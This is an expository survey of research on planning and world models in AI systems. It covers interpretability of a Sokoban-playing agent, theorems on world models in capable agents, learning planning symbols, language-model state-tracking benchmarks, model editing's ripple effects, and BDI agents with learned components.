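### A network that plans its moves

Plans are easier to look for than goals because an agent eventually carries them out, and researchers can then label its earlier activations with what it did. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an eight-by-eight grid. The player cannot pull a box, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

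The agent is model-free, meaning that its designers gave it no separate model of what its actions do. Its network has three layers that store information from one move to the next. Before each move, the network runs through all three layers three times, and each run is called a tick. Every layer keeps 32 numbers for each square of the board.

Bush and colleagues guessed that the agent would plan square by square, and probed for two facts about each square:

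- the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, if it ever does;
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it, if it ever does.

Each fact has five possible values, the four directions and "never". The simplest probe was given only the 32 activations for the square in question. It did far better than a probe given the same square of the board, so the activations contained information about the future that the square's appearance did not reveal. Adding the neighbouring squares' activations hardly helped, which suggests that the network stores each part of the plan in the activations for the square it concerns.

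When Bush and colleagues drew the decoded directions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grew at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some puzzles the network first formed a short route that a wall blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. The researchers made the agent stand still for five moves, which gave it fifteen extra ticks. Over those ticks, the decoded plan increasingly matched what the agent later did.

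They then altered the agent's plans, using puzzles with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations at the squares on the short route, and the vector for the desired direction at the start of the long route. The intervention counted as a success only if the agent took the long route and still solved the puzzle, which excluded cases where the agent was merely confused. The table gives the success rates over 200 puzzles of each type.

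| Layer altered | Agent takes the long route | With random vectors | Agent pushes a box along the long route | With random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random vectors sometimes worked too, and their success rate varied widely from one set to another, so a low success rate for the probes' vectors would have meant little. In every layer, though, the probes' vectors succeeded much more often than the random ones. The decoded arrows therefore help determine what the agent does, and in this respect they resemble Bratman's intentions.

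### How the Sokoban network builds a plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined the weights of a network with the same design and found that they could read its plan without probes. Each of the 32 numbers kept for a square belongs to a channel, a grid of such numbers covering the whole board. Of the 96 channels in the three layers, 59 represent paths. A high value in a "right" channel at some square means that the agent will push a box right from there.

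The network extends a path using small grids of weights, which compute a square's new value from the values around it. These weights spread high values forward from boxes and backward from targets, one square at a time. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a blocked path and erase it so that another can form. When a box has two possible routes, the one with the higher values suppresses the other.

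Several experiments support this account. When Taufeeque and colleagues wiped what the path channels had stored from earlier moves, the share of puzzles solved fell by 57.6 per cent. Wiping the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent, while wiping 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3 per cent. By strengthening the path-extending weights, they got an agent trained on ten-by-ten boards to solve a puzzle on a forty-by-forty board. They found the same mechanisms in four other networks they trained separately.

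Their results also show that a good probe can mislead. Editing the agent-movement channels directly made the agent take a chosen alternative action in 53.2 per cent of cases, compared with 20.7 per cent for edits based on a probe, which had given weight to channels that were merely correlated with the plan.

The weights that extend paths are part of a model of how actions change the world, since they encode where a push will move a box and rule out pushes into walls. Training produced this model, but the designers chose a type of network in which each square's values depend on its neighbours, which suits a game whose actions have only local effects.

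The network's aim differs slightly from the one its designers rewarded. Training penalised every move by 0.1, but the values in the path channels do not reflect a path's length. The agent tends to take shorter routes because they connect a box to a target sooner and then suppress competing routes. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. An observer who inferred from the agent's behaviour that it disliked long routes would have predicted its moves well in ordinary puzzles but been wrong about their cause.

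They describe the agent as a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that itself pursues a goal by internal reasoning. Its goal of having boxes on targets consists at least partly of the weights that start paths at the targets and at the boxes, whereas in STRIPS the goal is a separate formula. Changing the agent's goal would require finding and changing these weights.

### Judging a language model by its own map

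An observer who does not know what an agent believes can mistake its goal, as when the parcel robot did not know about a locked door. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues tried to decode the agent's beliefs first. The agent, OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B, had to reach a goal square in grids with walls, and it received each whole grid as text.

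A non-linear probe decoded what was in each square with about 70 per cent accuracy. The decoded maps usually placed the agent and the goal close to their true positions but showed the walls poorly. Arghal and colleagues then checked each move against the best moves on the decoded map. Of the moves that were mistakes on the true grid, 57.9 per cent on average were correct on the decoded one. The researchers conclude that a substantial share of the model's failures came from an inaccurate internal map of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

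This is the right kind of evidence, but it is weaker than it looks, partly because a wrong map will sometimes justify a wrong move by chance. Overall, the model's moves fitted the true grid slightly better than they fitted the decoded maps. They fitted the decoded maps better once Arghal and colleagues allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal, but this also gives any move more ways to count as correct. Altering activations in a single layer had no effect on the model's behaviour, which changed only when the researchers altered all the layers at once.

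Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) found a wider gap between what probes can decode and what a model does. In *Represented but Not Used*, they tested three language models on a five-by-five grid where the models could see only the neighbouring squares and had to remember the rest. For each possible move, they calculated the remaining distance to the goal on the map revealed so far. A linear probe could rank the moves by this distance. In 34 to 58 per cent of situations, depending on the model, the probe ranked the best move first but the model chose a worse one. The reverse happened in less than 2 per cent.

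Adding the probe's direction to the activations had little consistent effect on the models' choices. Luo and colleagues then compared activations from matched situations, such as the same grid with a square blocked or free, and learned how the activations changed with the values of the moves. Edits based on these changes were more effective, mainly in the later layers. Applying them throughout a game raised one model's success rate from 14 to 30 per cent.

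These models may not have known the better move, even when the decoded ranking favored it. An agent normally acts to get what it wants, given what it believes, and Chalmers considers this principle plausibly part of what believing and desiring are. If the ranking were a belief, the models would normally act on it, but they often don't. By Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use, the ranking is at best a weak candidate for a model's own judgment about which move is better. It could instead be information from which the model could form such a judgment but seldom does.

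### What a capable agent's policy must contain

Probing requires someone to guess what to look for in a particular network. *General agents contain world models*, by Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), instead proves that one can recover a model of the environment from the policy of any sufficiently capable agent, however it was built or trained. Richens and colleagues use "world model" to mean an approximation of P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The term can be used more loosely, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that one can view even a policy as implicitly containing a world model.

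They assume that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that the probabilities of moving between states never change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the whole state and receives its goal as an input. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as getting the parcel to B and then returning to A, or a choice between such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the highest possible, where δ is its failure rate.

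From the policy alone, one can then calculate an estimate P̂ of each probability P, with an error of at most:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

The method gives the agent either-or goals and observes which alternative it pursues. Suppose the parcel robot's worn gripper picks up the parcel on 80 per cent of attempts. An observer could set the robot the goal of succeeding either in more than 70 of 100 attempts or in at most 70, and require it to commit to one alternative with its first move. A competent robot would choose the first alternative, but would choose the second if the threshold were 90. The threshold at which its choice switches is therefore evidence of how reliable the gripper is.

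With P = 0.8 and a failure rate of 0.1, the error is at most about 0.19 for goals of depth 11, 0.06 for depth 101, and 0.02 for depth 1,001. An agent that can handle longer goals must therefore encode a more accurate model in its policy. But Richens and colleagues proved that an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes can be optimal even though no information about the probabilities can be recovered from its policy.

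The theorem requires an agent to do reasonably well on every goal, which is demanding. Richens and colleagues also tested trained agents that didn't meet this requirement, in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, but the models recovered from them still had a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state.

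The theorem shows that the policy encodes the model, but Richens and colleagues stress that it does not show that the agent uses the model to plan, or what the agent knows in any deeper sense. It also cannot reveal the agent's goals, because the observer has to supply them. Planning derives a policy from a model and a goal, inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a policy and a model, and this method derives a model from a policy and its goals. The theorem does not cover the original CoinRun agent, which did not take goals as input.

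### From a table of transitions to a list of effects

Even a perfect transition model does not solve the frame problem the way STRIPS does. For the parcel robot, such a model is a table with 36 rows, one for each combination of twelve states and three actions. The fact that going through a door leaves it open appears only as a pattern across many rows. With 100 fluents there could be 2¹⁰⁰ states, and a STRIPS operator is useful because it covers a vast number of rows by listing only the few facts that change.

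To get operators from the table, someone has to divide each state into separate facts, and the table does not determine how. RobotIn and ParcelIn could describe where the robot and the parcel are, but so could RobotIn and Together, where Together is true when both are in the same room. Both vocabularies distinguish the same arrangements, but the actions have different effects in each.

| Action | Changes in the first vocabulary | Changes in the second vocabulary |
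|---|---|---|
| Going empty-handed | RobotIn | RobotIn and Together |
| Going with the parcel | RobotIn and ParcelIn | RobotIn |

If we instead numbered the states at random and used the binary digits as facts, an action might change almost all of the facts, even though the transition table would be the same. Whether "most things stay the same" therefore depends on the choice of predicates, which is Fodor's point about fridgeons. The table also doesn't contain a goal, since it is equally correct for a robot that wants the parcel in A.

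### Learning symbols from skills

One answer is to let a robot's abilities determine the vocabulary. George Konidaris, Leslie Kaelbling and Tomás Lozano-Pérez took this approach in *From Skills to Symbols* (2018). Their robot already had a set of skills, such as picking something up, but sensed the world only as continuous numbers. From experience, it learned a precondition for each skill, which is the range of sensor readings from which the skill works, and an effect, which is the range of readings the skill leads to. A plan is sound if each skill leaves the robot within the range where the next one works.

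Each symbol therefore names a set of readings that matters to some skill. It follows that a robot that acquires new skills needs a new set of symbols, as Konidaris had noted in *Constructing Abstraction Hierarchies Using a Skill-Symbol Loop* (2015). He proposed a repeated process in which the robot learns skills, builds symbols from them, and then learns more abstract skills in terms of those symbols. *Learning High-Level Planning Symbols from Intrinsically Motivated Experience* (2019) applied the 2018 procedure to skills a robot had learned for itself, and examined how the quality of the symbols related to how well the procedure generalised from the robot's experience.

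The operators still need effects that do not depend on the situation, so the procedure has to split "go to the other room" into two skills, as the designer did for STRIPS. Each split requires enough experience to show that the two cases differ.

### Learning symbols from images

*Classical Planning in Deep Latent Space* (Asai and Fukunaga, 2017) describes Latplan, a planning program that does not need a set of skills and learns from pairs of unlabelled images showing a scene before and after an action. One network learns to compress each image into a string of true-or-false values and to reconstruct the image from the string. Another learns which changes to the string count as the same action. A user then supplies pictures of the present state and the goal, and a planner searches for a sequence of strings that connects them, which the program turns back into images. Asai and Fukunaga tested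 Latplan on picture versions of a sliding-tile puzzle, the Towers of Hanoi, and LightsOut, in which pressing a light also switches its neighbours.

The learned symbols can be unstable. Two slightly different pictures of the same arrangement may produce different strings, because values the network doesn't need to reconstruct the image can vary freely. The frame assumption then fails for a new reason, because a symbol can change when nothing in the scene has. *Classical Planning in Deep Latent Space* (2021), a later account of Latplan, reports that the symbols become more stable if training makes each value false by default.

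In LightsOut, pressing a light in the middle of the board switches five lights, and each goes on or off depending on its previous state. STRIPS would need 32 operators for that one button, one for each combination of the five lights. With PDDL's conditional effects, one operator is enough, but a learner then has to discover the conditions as well as the effects.

Latplan also assumes that the images show everything relevant and that actions are deterministic. The goal has to be a single complete state, so a user who wants the parcel in B must provide a picture that also shows where the robot should be. The STRIPS goal formula did not specify the robot's position.

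Later researchers combined symbols with learned skills. *Learning Neuro-Symbolic Skills for Bilevel Planning* (2022) reverses Konidaris's starting point and learns skills from symbols that a designer supplies. A symbolic planner proposes a sequence of skills, and a second process searches for specific movements to carry them out. *Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning* (2025) learns both the symbols and the skills from recorded demonstrations, and *Bilevel Planning with Learned Symbolic Abstractions from Interaction Data* (2026) learns symbols from a robot's interactions with its surroundings.

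If a robot plans with learned operators, an observer can read its goal and its model of the world, much as with STRIPS. But the methods that learn these operators build a new planner rather than extract operators from a network that already has a policy, so they cannot show what goal the CoinRun agent was pursuing.

The symbols also cover only what the training data made useful. If none of a robot's skills has depended on whether there is a bomb on the wagon, nothing would lead the skill-based procedure to create a symbol for bombs. Dennett's R1 had the information that the bomb was on the wagon, but this robot could not represent the bomb in its plans or have the goal of getting away from it.

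## Language models and the facts an action leaves unchanged, 2023 to 2026

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts the next word or part of a word. It already has a word for bombs, and its training text contains a great deal about what they do, which gives it an advantage over a robot that has to build its symbols from its own skills. But it keeps no separate list of facts about the current state, and it has nothing like a STRIPS operator, with add and delete lists for changing one.

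Suppose a text states that the parcel is in A, the robot is in B and the door is open, and then that the robot goes to A and picks up the parcel. If asked whether the door is open, a language model can use both its training on many stories in which doors stay open after people walk through them and the sentence "the door is open", which is still in the text. But that sentence would still be there if somebody had shut the door in the meantime. Because the text records earlier states as well as the current one, the model has to infer which sentences are still true.

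One way to do this is to write out the new state after each action and then answer the question from that state. Logicians call the corresponding method progression. It works forward from the initial state, whereas regression works backward from the question.

### Testing whether a model can follow a story

Researchers have built several plain-English tests of whether language models can track which facts an action leaves unchanged. TRAC (2023) uses only the blocks world, and its stories have at most five actions. ActionReasoningBench (2025) covers several planning domains and has stories of up to 19 actions. ACPBench (2025) also covers several domains, with true-or-false and multiple-choice questions. All three have questions about what is true after a sequence of actions, whether an action is possible, or both. TRAC and ACPBench also have questions about whether a sequence is a plan for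 a given goal.

One question from ActionReasoningBench describes several depots with crates, pallets, hoists and trucks. Crate 0 starts with nothing on top of it. Truck 2 then drives from depot 1 to depot 0. The question is whether every statement in a list is now true, and the first statement is "crate0 is not clear of any crates", meaning something is on top of crate 0. The answer is false, provided that driving a truck leaves the crates as they were.

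*ProRAC* (Wu and Liu, 2025) used all three tests to compare ordinary prompting with a method based on progression. The method first has a language model extract the initial state, the list of actions and the question. It then calls the model once for each action, giving it that action and the current state. In each call, the model checks whether the action is possible and writes out the new state of every object. At the end, the model compares the question with the final state.

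Wu and Liu described the actions in each domain in English, with preconditions and effects. The only effect they give for driving is that the truck is at its destination. They do not mention the crates, so the model has to supply the frame assumption itself.

On TRAC, this method got every question right with all three models that Wu and Liu tried, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3. Ordinary prompting scored between 73 and 98 per cent. The results on ActionReasoningBench varied more. The table gives the percentage of correct answers to that benchmark's state-tracking questions, first with ordinary prompting and then with ProRAC.

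| Domain | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depots | 74 → 95 | 82 → 66 | 76 → 82 |
| Driverlog | 80 → 83 | 56 → 68 | 76 → 88 |
| Mystery | 74 → 86 | 59 → 59 | 76 → 100 |
| Grippers | 83 → 90 | 67 → 70 | 80 → 100 |
| Satellite | 67 → 84 | 61 → 78 | 64 → 78 |
| Spanner | 72 → 94 | 83 → 81 | 79 → 71 |
| Visitall | 80 → 53 | 67 → 60 | 73 → 69 |

ProRAC usually helped the two larger models but helped GPT-4o-mini in only three of the seven domains. All three models did worse with it in Visitall, where the initial state lists every connection between locations. Wu and Liu suggest that this much information makes it hard for a model to extract and update the state. The connections never change, yet the model has to copy them after every action. Thielscher's fluent calculus avoids this copying by letting a single variable stand for everything an action does not affect.

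These scores are weak evidence. The models were old by late 2025. The percentages suggest that many of the ActionReasoningBench scores rest on a few dozen questions, and some on about 15. Every ACPBench score is a multiple of 10, which suggests that each rests on ten questions.

Some of the benchmark's answers were also wrong. It marks one sequence of 19 actions as possible, although in the second action a hoist puts down a crate it is not holding. The actions are in alphabetical order, which may explain the mistake. Wu and Liu corrected the errors they found while reviewing the models' answers, but they could not check every question. Such a review is more likely to catch a wrong label when a model's answer differs from it.

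### Are these the classical problems?

Wu and Liu sorted the models' mistakes under the three classical headings, without giving counts.

- Frame: the model changes facts about an object that the action did not affect, or fails to change facts about one that it did.
- Ramification: the model misses an indirect effect. For example, when somebody takes a block off another and puts it on the table, the model records that the moved block is clear but not that the block underneath is now clear too.
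- Qualification: the model overlooks that an action's preconditions are true, or invents extra ones. GPT-4o-mini was especially prone to inventing them.

They conclude that the three problems are still serious obstacles for language models. The models' errors do resemble the classical problems, but those problems are about what a designer has to write down. McCarthy and Hayes could not derive that a telephone stays where it is, because their premises did not imply it. In these tests a suitable rule is easy to state, but the model sometimes fails to follow it. Failing to record a change that an action causes is not a frame problem. In the usual STRIPS version of the blocks world, the operator's add list states that the lower block becomes clear, so a model that misses this change has failed to apply a listed effect. A model that invents preconditions has the opposite problem from the designer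 in McCarthy's puzzle, who could never list enough of them.

The mistakes are better described as errors in keeping track of the state. That explains why writing the state down helps until there is too much to copy.

### Agents that lose track of what they have done

Keeping track of what has and hasn't changed matters more when a model acts over many steps. *RefactorBench* (Gautam, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 100 refactoring tasks, in which they had to reorganise a program's code without changing what it does. Each task required edits to at least two files. Renaming a function, for instance, breaks every file that still uses the old name, so the agent has to remember what it renamed and find everything the change affects.

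Given the standard instructions, an agent based on GPT-4 completed about a fifth of the tasks, while a human programmer with five minutes per task completed 87 per cent. When Gautam and colleagues combined three tasks that the agent could do separately into one longer task, the agent failed every time.

They also tested state tracking on its own by giving a model a list of preferences in 15 categories, followed by a growing series of changes, such as moving dogs to the dislikes. The model then had to write out the current list. Over 125 runs, errors rose roughly in proportion to the number of changes.

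Part of the trouble was that the agent's software, to keep the text short, showed the model only the last five steps, while a typical run had more than fifty. Gautam and colleagues therefore added a summary of all the agent's earlier edits, which the software updated before each new step. Success rose by an average of 43.9 per cent in relative terms. The software now did part of what STRIPS does, by keeping a record of changes outside the component that reasons about them. Gautam and colleagues also report preliminary results in which newer models trained to reason at length solved many more of the tasks.

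Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, described planning tasks to agents in English and checked every action against a PDDL model that the agents could not see. Some agents had to write a complete plan in advance. Others acted step by step and could ask for the current state at any time, so they did not need to remember everything, but an impossible action ended the run.

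With its best prompt, GPT-4o solved 77.5 per cent of the solvable tasks when planning in advance, but at most 40 per cent when acting step by step. Acting step by step cannot be harder in principle, because an agent can ask for the full description, write a complete plan, and then carry it out. The agents acting step by step checked the state before only 7.3 per cent of their actions. Infrequent checking cannot explain the whole gap, because the systems that planned in advance could not check at all. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues think it more likely that the agents committed to single actions before they had a complete plan.

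A fifth of the tasks had no solution. The systems recognised this in 32 of 360 attempts, and wrongly gave up on a solvable task only once in 1,440 attempts. This persistence looks like Rao and Georgeff's blind commitment, in which an agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded, but it would also fit a single-minded agent, which gives up if it believes the goal is impossible, that had not realised that it was. Telling the two apart would require knowing whether the systems believed the goal was possible.

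This study appeared in October 2026 but used only GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and smaller versions of each. The researchers chose models not trained in long reasoning because the prompting methods being tested were designed for them. The results therefore do not show how well current models plan.

### What frontier models can do

In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested language models on 360 new tasks they had generated in eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The models received the tasks in PDDL and could not use tools, and a separate program checked every plan. The tasks were hard, with up to 477 blocks in the blocks world. For comparison, the researchers ran three conventional planners for up to 30 minutes on each task.

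| System | Tasks solved | Tasks solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more tasks than Scorpion Maidu, which had won one of the competition's main tracks. It solved 44 tasks to Scorpion Maidu's 23 in Childsnack, a domain with repetitive plans, but only 16 to 31 in Rovers. Several of the language models' plans had more than 200 steps, and one by GPT-5 had 1,729. In a valid plan, every precondition must be true when its action is carried out, so a model that wrongly changed a few facts along the way would be unlikely to produce a valid plan that long. The models' main drawback is that they require large clusters of specialised chips, while the planners need one processor core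 and often finish in seconds.

For the last column, the researchers replaced every name with a random string, so an action for driving a truck no longer mentioned a truck. Gemini 3.1 Pro still often identified four of the eight domains from their structure. It never identified the other four, but it solved 134 tasks in them, down from 141 with the original names. It could not have relied on knowledge of how trucks or elevators behave in those four domains, so it must have used the listed effects.

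Smaller models are less consistent. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, tested models with up to 27 billion parameters on ACPBench Hard, a version of ACPBench that requires written answers. Qwen3.5-27B correctly answered 76 per cent of questions about the result of an action, but only 7 per cent of questions about which actions could ever become possible. The second kind of question requires considering many states at once. Larger models did better on the first kind but hardly any better on the second.

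Huang and colleagues also found that the original format overstates the models' ability. With reasoning allowed, the models averaged 63 per cent on the second kind of question when they only had to answer true or false, and 3 per cent when they had to write the answer themselves. The models had a different problem with questions about the result of an action. They often failed to use information that was present, as in the grid experiments of Luo and colleagues. A linear probe could usually detect from a model's activations whether a proposed answer was right, and in 45 per cent of cases the probe was right and the model's own judgement was wrong.

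### Which frame problem does success overcome?

A valid plan of several hundred steps shows that a model can apply the frame assumption reliably over a long sequence, but not that it has solved the logical problem of finding a compact statement from which persistence follows. PDDL, the language used in these tests, already provides a solution: the files list each action's effects, and the rules of PDDL leave all other facts unchanged. The model follows this convention, which was invented for STRIPS, but may apply it incorrectly, so Corrêa and colleagues needed a program to check the plans.

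Long PDDL plans have even less bearing on the relevance problem, because the person who writes the PDDL files has already decided which facts can matter. Dennett's first robot, R1, would not have been in danger if it had received a PDDL description that listed the bomb and stated that pulling the wagon also moves the bomb.

Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, tried to test directly whether models can judge relevance. The model plays a city guide and receives ten facts about the city, including a broken-down car, an apartment building that could collapse at any moment, delayed trains and mimosa in bloom. It has to say which facts affect a user's route to the library. The prompt then adds that a path is closed and that the user also wants to take a train to a museum, and the model has to revise the route. OpenAI's o3 averaged 53.6 points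 out of 60 over five attempts, and GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged between 41 and 47. Most of the small open models scored 10 or less.

Oka suggests that some models may be acquiring the abilities needed to respond to the frame problem. But the study used a single task, and GPT-4o graded all the answers, including its own. The task also removes most of the difficulty, because it gives the model a list of ten items and tells it to sort them. Dennett's third robot had to dismiss thousands of irrelevant facts without a short list to start from.

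Refactoring is a better test. The programs in RefactorBench average more than 2,000 files, a typical solution changes about four of them, and the standard instructions don't specify which. An agent that solved these tasks reliably and in a reasonable time would be finding what is relevant without a designer's list. That would be practical progress on the relevance problem, and would count against Fodor's suspicion that machines of this kind cannot make it. It would not answer the philosophers' question of how the system does it. The evidence would also be limited to the kinds of consequence that the tests check for, since an agent can pass every test of a program's structure and still miss a danger that no test covers.

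### Which other answers should an edit change?

Language models also store facts from training, some of which later become false. One can add a new fact directly to a knowledge base, an older kind of program. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025) point out in *Contemporary Agent Technology* that a language model has no such operation. A statement in the prompt lasts only for that conversation. Further training can change what the model has stored, but it is expensive and can alter much else. Researchers have therefore developed model editing, which adjusts some of the model's weights so that it gives a new answer to one question.

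This raises the frame problem again, for stored facts. An edit resembles an action with one fact on its delete list and another on its add list, and one has to know what else should change. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, stated this precisely. They write a fact as a triple (e, r, o), such as (Messi, team, Paris Saint-Germain), and an edit as:

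δ: (e, r, o) → (e, r, o*)

The ripple effect R(δ) is the set of other triples that the model has to add, change or delete to reflect the world after the edit. If an edit changes Messi's team to Inter Miami, the model may also have to change his league and country of residence, but not who his mother is.

Earlier tests of model editing had checked only whether an edited model gave the new answer under different wordings and whether unrelated facts stayed the same. Cohen and colleagues built a test with 5,000 edits and applied three popular editing methods to five models. The methods usually changed the intended fact but often failed to update other facts that followed from it. Putting the new fact in the prompt worked better than any of the three methods.

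Those methods and models date from 2023. *SUIT* (2025) gives scores for an older method, MEMIT, and two newer ones, AlphaEdit and SUIT, on 100 of the edits, all about well-known subjects. The examples in the table are for a hypothetical edit that gives the musician Prince an additional sibling.

| What should happen | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical consequences change: Prince is now that person's sibling | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
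| Facts reached through the new sibling change: the professions of Prince's siblings | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Facts reached through Prince change: the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The edit applies to Prince under his full name | 0.13 | 1 | 1 |
| Prince's other siblings stay | 0.07 | 1 | 1 |
| Unrelated facts about Prince stay, such as who his mother is | 0.22 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

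The newer methods are much better at leaving the other siblings unchanged, though they still do poorly on other facts about the same person. They have made little progress on logical consequences and none on the third test. In frame-problem terms, they have improved at persistence more than at ramifications. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) aims to predict ripple effects from how entangled a model's representations are, and *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) proposes optimising an edit together with neighbouring facts.

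These tests assume that the right answers are known, but Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that they often are not. Suppose a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. Both could be American, both Canadian, or both something else, and it is unclear what probability the model should give to each. A rule that minimises change cannot decide between the first two, because each changes one man's nationality. The Yale shooting problem involved the same kind of tie. Hase and colleagues add that the right response also depends on the model's other beliefs, which researchers had not checked.

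An edit also doesn't specify whether the world has changed or the earlier belief was wrong, because an editing method receives only a sentence and its new ending. "The Space Needle is in London" might mean that somebody has moved the tower, or that it was never in Seattle. If it was moved, the model should still say that it stood in Seattle in 1962; otherwise it should not. The logic of Shapiro and colleagues handled such cases by always treating the agent as mistaken.

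Hase and colleagues also ask how much effort a model should spend on making its beliefs consistent instead of pursuing its goals, which is Fodor's question of when to stop thinking. A more basic doubt is whether a language model has one set of beliefs to revise. It might instead imitate different speakers in different contexts, and an edit may then change what one speaker would say but not what the others would.

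To get a clear standard, the researchers trained a language model from scratch on sentences generated from a database and fitted a Bayesian model to the same data. The Bayesian model gives exact probabilities for related facts after any edit, and the edited language model's probabilities consistently diverged from them. The experiment avoids the dispute about which answers are right, but only because the researchers made up a world in which their own assumptions determine the right answers.

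### Translating the problem for a planner

A language model that tracks facts unreliably could leave that work to a reliable program. In LLM+P (2023), the model translates an English problem into PDDL, an ordinary planner finds the plan, and the model translates the plan back into English. LLM+AL (2025) works similarly, but with a symbolic solver and an action language, which is a formal notation for what actions do. Recent papers on generating PDDL with language models include *PDDLCoder* (2026) and *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers* (2026).

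In such a system, the planner correctly applies the frame assumption to whatever description the model has written, even if that description is wrong. Suppose the model translates an account of the parcel robot and leaves ParcelIn(A) off the delete list for carrying the parcel to B. The planner will treat having the parcel in both rooms as an achievable goal, and a program that checks plans against the same description will approve the result, because neither can detect the mistake in the description. Wu and Liu report that LLM+AL needed human help because the language model sometimes failed repeatedly to translate a problem correctly.

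Huang and colleagues measured how much of the error comes from this step. They had Qwen3.5-27B write a Python program that described each task and listed its states, and then answer from the program's output. This reduced the score from 57 to 35 per cent on questions about whether a fact could ever become true, and from 76 to 13 per cent on questions about the result of an action. Most failures on the questions they examined came from mistakes in how the program described the task or listed its states. The program's list was right in 325 of 1,040 cases, and in all of those the final answer was right too. When the researchers supplied a correct and complete list, the score on the first kind of question rose to 70 per cent.

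An existing planner would remove the mistakes in listing states, but not those in describing the task. Larger models may well make fewer mistakes in the description, but translating the task still requires deciding which facts exist and what each action changes, as the designer did for STRIPS. A language model can do this faster than a person and for more subjects, but its omissions have the same consequences.

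### BDI programs with learned parts

A related proposal is to keep the explicit beliefs and intentions of a BDI program and use learned models for some of its steps. Agiollo and Omicini (2025), in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, survey such systems by whether the learned model turns observations into beliefs, proposes goals, chooses which goals become intentions, or selects actions. They worry that designers who simply build an agent around a language model treat beliefs and intentions as unnecessary, and so lose concepts that help people design a system properly. Many agents built around language models already keep a written account of their situation, which one could regard as a set of beliefs.

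How much this reveals about the agent depends on what the learned model does in it. A language model might process the parcel robot's camera image and add parcel(A) to the robot's list of beliefs, while an AgentSpeak program does everything else. The robot then has a definite belief and a definite intention under AgentSpeak's definitions. If the model has mistaken an identical box for the parcel, the belief is false, and an engineer can find it in the list. If the model also chooses the actions, the program may still store the intention to deliver the parcel, but whether the robot acts on it depends on the model. The stored intention is then a claim about the robot that somebody has to test against its behaviour.

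Zuppiroli, Longo and colleagues (2025), in *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency*, propose a common vocabulary for such records. It covers which beliefs led to a desire, which desire an intention fulfils, and when each belief, desire or intention began and ended. They use it both in prompts for language models and in a rule-based agent program. The recorded times could show whether the robot still intended to deliver the parcel after the door had locked, but only if the system recorded an end time when the robot gave up. If a language model keeps the records, this again depends on the model updating them correctly.
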